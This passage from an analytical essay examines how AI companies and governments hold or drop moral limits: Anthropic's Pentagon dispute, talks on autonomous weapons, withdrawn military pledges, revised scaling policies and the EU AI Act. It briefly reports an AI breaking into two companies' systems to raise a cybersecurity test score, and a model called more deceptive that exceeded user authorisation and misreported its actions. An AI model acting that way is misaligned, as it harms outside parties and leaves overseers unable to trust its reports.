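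But Anthropic's reasons were mostly practical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. The limit on surveillance seems closer to a principle, because he thought AI could undermine democratic values in ways that lawmakers hadn't foreseen, though he also worried that it might collect more than its users intended. If Anthropic did offer to make exceptions by telephone, that offer is inconsistent with an absolute refusal. The company seems to have held a conditional limit about as firmly as people hold a taboo.

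A taboo is harder to find in the government's behaviour. Officials openly asked for the freedom to use AI in any lawful way, and none seems to have been embarrassed to ask. People can also face moral outrage for keeping a red line, as well as for crossing one. Trump wrote that Anthropic's "selfishness is putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and Hegseth accused it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". In Tetlock's terms, they were accusing the company of a taboo trade-off, weighing soldiers' lives against its terms of service.

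Anthropic also had plenty of public support. Those who filed briefs on its side in Washington included retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. This doesn't show that they all found autonomous weapons abhorrent, because some may have objected only to the punishment of Anthropic.

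The employees' brief didn't stop their employers from working with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was describing a rival that had just won the business his company had lost. Because Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts, other suppliers presumably had to accept some version of it. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

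So the refusal held but probably did little to limit what the military could do. Marshall's plan to use gas failed partly because several people had to agree to it, and one of them wouldn't. But the military needs only one AI supplier to agree. If there were four capable companies, each with an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is only 24%. A taboo among AI companies would therefore have to be almost universal to deny an army anything, and a law that applied to every supplier would be far more effective than relying on companies' consciences.

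Even before the dispute, the limit existed only in the contract and depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic held the limit out of moral conviction, but it had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see how the military used Claude, so the Pentagon could have broken the limit without the company finding out.

The refusal forced the government to say publicly that it wanted the restrictions gone, and replacing Claude took months. The government also kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. The California court noted that the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the company's Mythos model in the spring, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration "not entirely aligned" on the company. If Claude had been much better than its rivals for military work, Anthropic would have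 had more bargaining power, but it would also have been a more tempting target for the Defense Production Act.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind every supplier and every army at once. Governments have discussed one since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention requires consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

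On 21 November 2026 the member governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, the Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

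Few governments openly argue that machines should decide whom to kill. They can accept the moral red line that the UN and the ICRC describe because "decide" is vague. France says a human must remain in the decision-making loop, while the United States asks for appropriate judgment. The drone at the petrol station might pass one test and fail the other, depending on whether choosing the station counts as the decision.

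Weapons in this war can change a lot in two years, about the time between the Bakhmut test and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Some analysts told AFP that the talks wouldn't keep pace with the weapons. Armies hardly needed blinding lasers, but two armies have already used these weapons, and both think they may save their own soldiers.

### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Some experts think a ban on autonomous weapons would be a mistake because these weapons could be safer than the ones they replace. An artillery shell lands on its coordinates even if a bus has stopped there since the gunner fired. A weapon with a camera and good software could detect the bus and turn away. A piloted drone that loses its signal may come down anywhere, while an autonomous one can continue to its target or abandon the attack. A machine has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold fire until the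 target is confirmed because no crew is in danger. Kramer reports that some experts would require future weapons to carry AI to make them safer.

This argument is serious because it compares autonomous weapons with what armies actually use, not with a careful human who has plenty of time. If it is right, a ban would lead to civilian deaths. Most Americans in the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues accepted the autonomous drone on those terms.

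But greater accuracy protects civilians only if the people who program the weapon want to spare them. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks. Better software would have helped the drone that hit a wall in July reach the tanks.

An increase in attacks can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. To take invented figures, suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks with piloted drones and hits the wrong person in 10% of them, making 100 mistakes. Autonomous drones cut the error rate to 5%, but because they don't each need a pilot, the army carries out 3,000 attacks and makes 150 mistakes. A quicker victory might save more people than the extra attacks kill, but a lower error rate doesn't by itself determine how many civilians will die.

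The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, twelve days after the Geneva agreement, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Since 2021 the organisation has recommended banning these weapons, along with any whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest.

Singling out weapons that target people makes practical sense. A tank is a military target whenever the enemy is using it, and it is easy to recognise. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot a person depends much more on what that person is doing. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected, and a farmer with a spade may look a lot like a fighter with a rifle. The argument from dignity also applies most directly when a machine selects a human being as its target. And because the ban would still allow defences against missiles, a general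 couldn't reject it on the grounds that a human can't react in the last two seconds before impact.

The distinction leaves some hard cases. Software that targets trucks will also kill their drivers. The ban would cover the Bakhmut test, since those drones were set to destroy everything they encountered, but perhaps not the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was targeting propane tanks. Other rules already forbid deliberate attacks on civilian property, and Russia apparently ignored them.

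Governments may also struggle to reconcile such a ban with their recent decisions about mines. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is itself an autonomous weapon, in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Five European countries have just given up their promise not to use these mines. If they backed the ban, they would have to explain why they accept mines on their borders that can't tell a soldier from a child but reject weapons that sometimes can.

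## What commercial competition has done to limits on AI

Google and OpenAI ended two well-known promises about military AI by editing web pages, whereas the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give six months' notice. Competition has also put pressure on the capability thresholds that companies set.

### Two pledges that companies withdrew

Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Data Center Dynamics, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed applications Google would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms, and weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

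Google removed these promises on 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that when AFP asked why, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that didn't mention the promises. In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and human rights. A second Fortune article (2025) reports that they also described a "global competition" for "AI leadership".

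Hassabis and Manyika set Google's old limit against the survival of free societies, rather than arguing that AI weapons were harmless or that Google needed the money. That framing makes the choice look tragic in Tetlock's sense. The general made the same kind of argument about soldiers' lives.

OpenAI, by contrast, cited national security and didn't mention rivals when it loosened its limits on military use. Its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when it removed the second phrase (The Intercept, 2024). A spokesperson said that nobody could use OpenAI's tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create cybersecurity tools (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*).

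The old rule would have stopped OpenAI from helping to protect software, which is a fair complaint about it. But "no military use" was a simple line, like "no gas", and "no harm" isn't. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Two years later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits.

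Neither company drew attention to what it was removing, perhaps because its managers felt some shame or just wanted to avoid bad publicity. Either way, the prospect of embarrassment affected how the companies announced the removals but didn't prevent them.

### Thresholds that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training stronger models if its progress outran its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. The condition concerned only Anthropic's own models and safeguards, not what anyone else was doing.

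In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) described competition as only part of the problem. The company had also expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with volunteers might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

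Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it achieved this might have had to pause indefinitely while its rivals carried on.

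Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or have doubled the pace of AI progress.

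| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all those with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
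| One has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which people most want a red line to hold. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it doesn't promise to. The second row is what we would expect in an assurance game, but Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

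Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its framework partly dependent on what rivals do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development if the level is "Critical". But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

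OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to rivals, but they treat uncertainty about them in opposite ways. OpenAI needs evidence about what its rivals are doing before it can loosen its requirements, so the requirements stay in place when it can't tell. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only if it has such evidence, so uncertainty leaves it free to proceed without that delay. OpenAI's version is stricter as written in this respect, but less strict in another, because its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject the advice of its internal safety group.

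Companies also move thresholds for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to replicate autonomously, at the level it had originally specified, wasn't dangerous enough to trigger stricter safeguards automatically, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Other changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

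Each of these changes may have been right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or found its limit inconvenient. People could understand Google's change without technical knowledge, but few would notice, let alone be appalled, if a company changed its definition of an "insider".

### Which lasted longer

Google kept its principle for six years and eight months, and Anthropic kept its unconditional pause for two years and five months. There are too few cases to conclude that principles are more durable, and the limits faced different pressures. A more useful question is what happened when keeping a limit began to put the company at a disadvantage.

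Anthropic kept the part of its policy that covers filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, which it says it could build alone at reasonable cost. It dropped the more expensive commitment, to pause development, before it ever had to pause. Its 2026 policy states that "this situation has not yet arisen", referring to a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace. A company that weighs costs and benefits can foresee when a limit will become too expensive and may drop it in advance, whereas a person who holds a value sacred isn't supposed to plan for giving it up.

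OpenAI applied its limit on Critical models in 2026, when it classed a model as Critical for the first time. *OpenAI's Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes the model, Astra, which can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework allowed it to release Astra with stronger safeguards instead of abandoning it, and the company did so. The limit therefore didn't amount to the ban that some people wanted on AI with this capability.

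### The delays of 2026

OpenAI had begun slowing down before it reached that conclusion. In the summer of 2026 its AI had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but early tests suggested it might be dangerous too.

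OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the extra security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

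On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it kept to what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against its unauthorised behaviour.

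Two months later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted better security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

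Both companies defended their delays as judgements of risk rather than as taboos, and both expected to continue once the risk was lower. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that a later version might meet it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

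Acting on those judgements still uses up some of a company's lead. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion.

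This is evidence against the claim that companies under competitive pressure will slow down only if a law or a taboo makes them. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than a permanent limit, and outsiders can't check what the delay involved. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake delay. That is possible, but verification would then depend on a whistleblower.

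Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier round of slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

### Why a careful company might not stop alone

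RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, explains why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop by itself. Suppose its leaders think very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping while the rival continues would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Slowing everyone down might be better than either building quickly or stopping alone.

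The argument is valid, but it depends on the company actually being the safer one, and every company has a reason to believe that about itself. If four companies each think the other three are more dangerous, all four will race, and at least three of them will be wrong. A government that considered itself more humane than its enemy could use the same reasoning to justify building autonomous weapons.

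Someone who thought building superintelligence was wrong in itself would reject the bet whatever the odds. We don't think a guard should torture a prisoner because a colleague would otherwise do it more brutally. But a guard who refuses has to accept that the colleague may then do it, and an AI company that refused would have to accept the 40%. Amodei doesn't accept it, so he asks for a law under which the government would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

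### Bans that bind every competitor

The European Union already has a law that forbids some uses of AI outright. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause serious harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause serious harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters;
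- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using people's faces or other biometric data to infer such things as their race, religion or sexual orientation;
- using live face recognition, or similar methods, for policing in public places.

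The bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine offenders since that August.

Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people or victims of kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Employers and schools may use emotion-detection systems for medical or safety reasons.

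These exceptions follow the pattern that Tetlock found in individuals. Legislators let lives, safety and justice outweigh the ban, but not money. Higher productivity doesn't entitle a shop to read its workers' emotions, and saving money on police officers doesn't entitle a city to scan every face. The law treats those as taboo trade-offs and the search for a kidnapped child as a tragic one.

A law like this helps a company that would have kept the limit anyway. Suppose two software firms could each earn €20 million a year from a tool that reads workers' emotions. If only one sold it, that firm would also take €10 million of business from the other. Without a law, a firm that refuses on moral grounds gives up the €20 million and loses another €10 million if its rival sells the tool. If a ban stops both firms, it still gives up the €20 million but doesn't lose business to a less scrupulous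 rival. The firm also doesn't have to guess what its rival is doing, as Anthropic must under its policy.

The law must still deter the rival, who would gain €30 million by cheating. The maximum fine under Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large firm with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and cheating would be unprofitable if the chance of receiving the full fine exceeded about 43%. Real fines are often well below the maximum, though customers might also leave a firm that broke the law.

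Fines are hard to collect from companies outside Europe. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces taken from the internet. The authority used an older privacy law because the new ban wasn't yet in force. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't replace the pledges that Google and OpenAI withdrew. European governments have accepted absolute limits on AI where their companies might lose customers to a competitor, but not where they might lose territory to an enemy.

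### How moral pressure reaches a company

A taboo can bind a company whose managers don't share it, if they depend on people who do. Legislators have the most direct power, but only when they pass a law. After Google dropped its pledge, Senator Markey's office published a letter to the company criticising the vague language of its new principles. The letter could embarrass Google, but no American law required the company to have a pledge.

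Legislators have had more success making companies' existing practices mandatory. According to Anthropic, voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, which call for leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A company can still choose weak limits under such rules, but it can't easily keep them secret.

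Investors have rarely pressed companies to act on moral grounds. In 2019 some Amazon shareholders proposed that the company stop selling face-recognition software to governments until its board was satisfied that the software didn't endanger civil rights. The proposal won 2.4% of the vote. A year later, a few weeks of mass protests over the murder of George Floyd led Amazon to suspend police use of the software. The clearest point in favor of Anthropic's new shareholders is that they didn't prevent the delay.

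Customers can encourage or discourage limits on AI. Amodei says they sometimes push other companies to copy a responsible practice, but he gives no example. The American military, a rich customer, took its business elsewhere when Anthropic kept its limits. Customer pressure is less likely to support a limit on weapons, because the people most offended by the weapons aren't the ones buying them.

Staff have the best record of getting companies to accept limits. Their protests over Project Maven made Google let the contract lapse and publish its pledge. In 2026, employees of several AI companies and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The delays followed within months,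 but they can't be credited to the letter alone, because the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed executives at the same time. The letter also asked for coordination, which is easier for an employer to agree to than stopping alone.

Amodei describes a quieter form of pressure that works through hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account flatters his own company, but the mechanism is believable as long as good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

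Employee protest eventually failed at Google. The company dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the following year it removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Managers have less reason to listen to objectors they can replace. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a model that could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company with such a model would need the strongest limits but would have much less to fear from a walkout.
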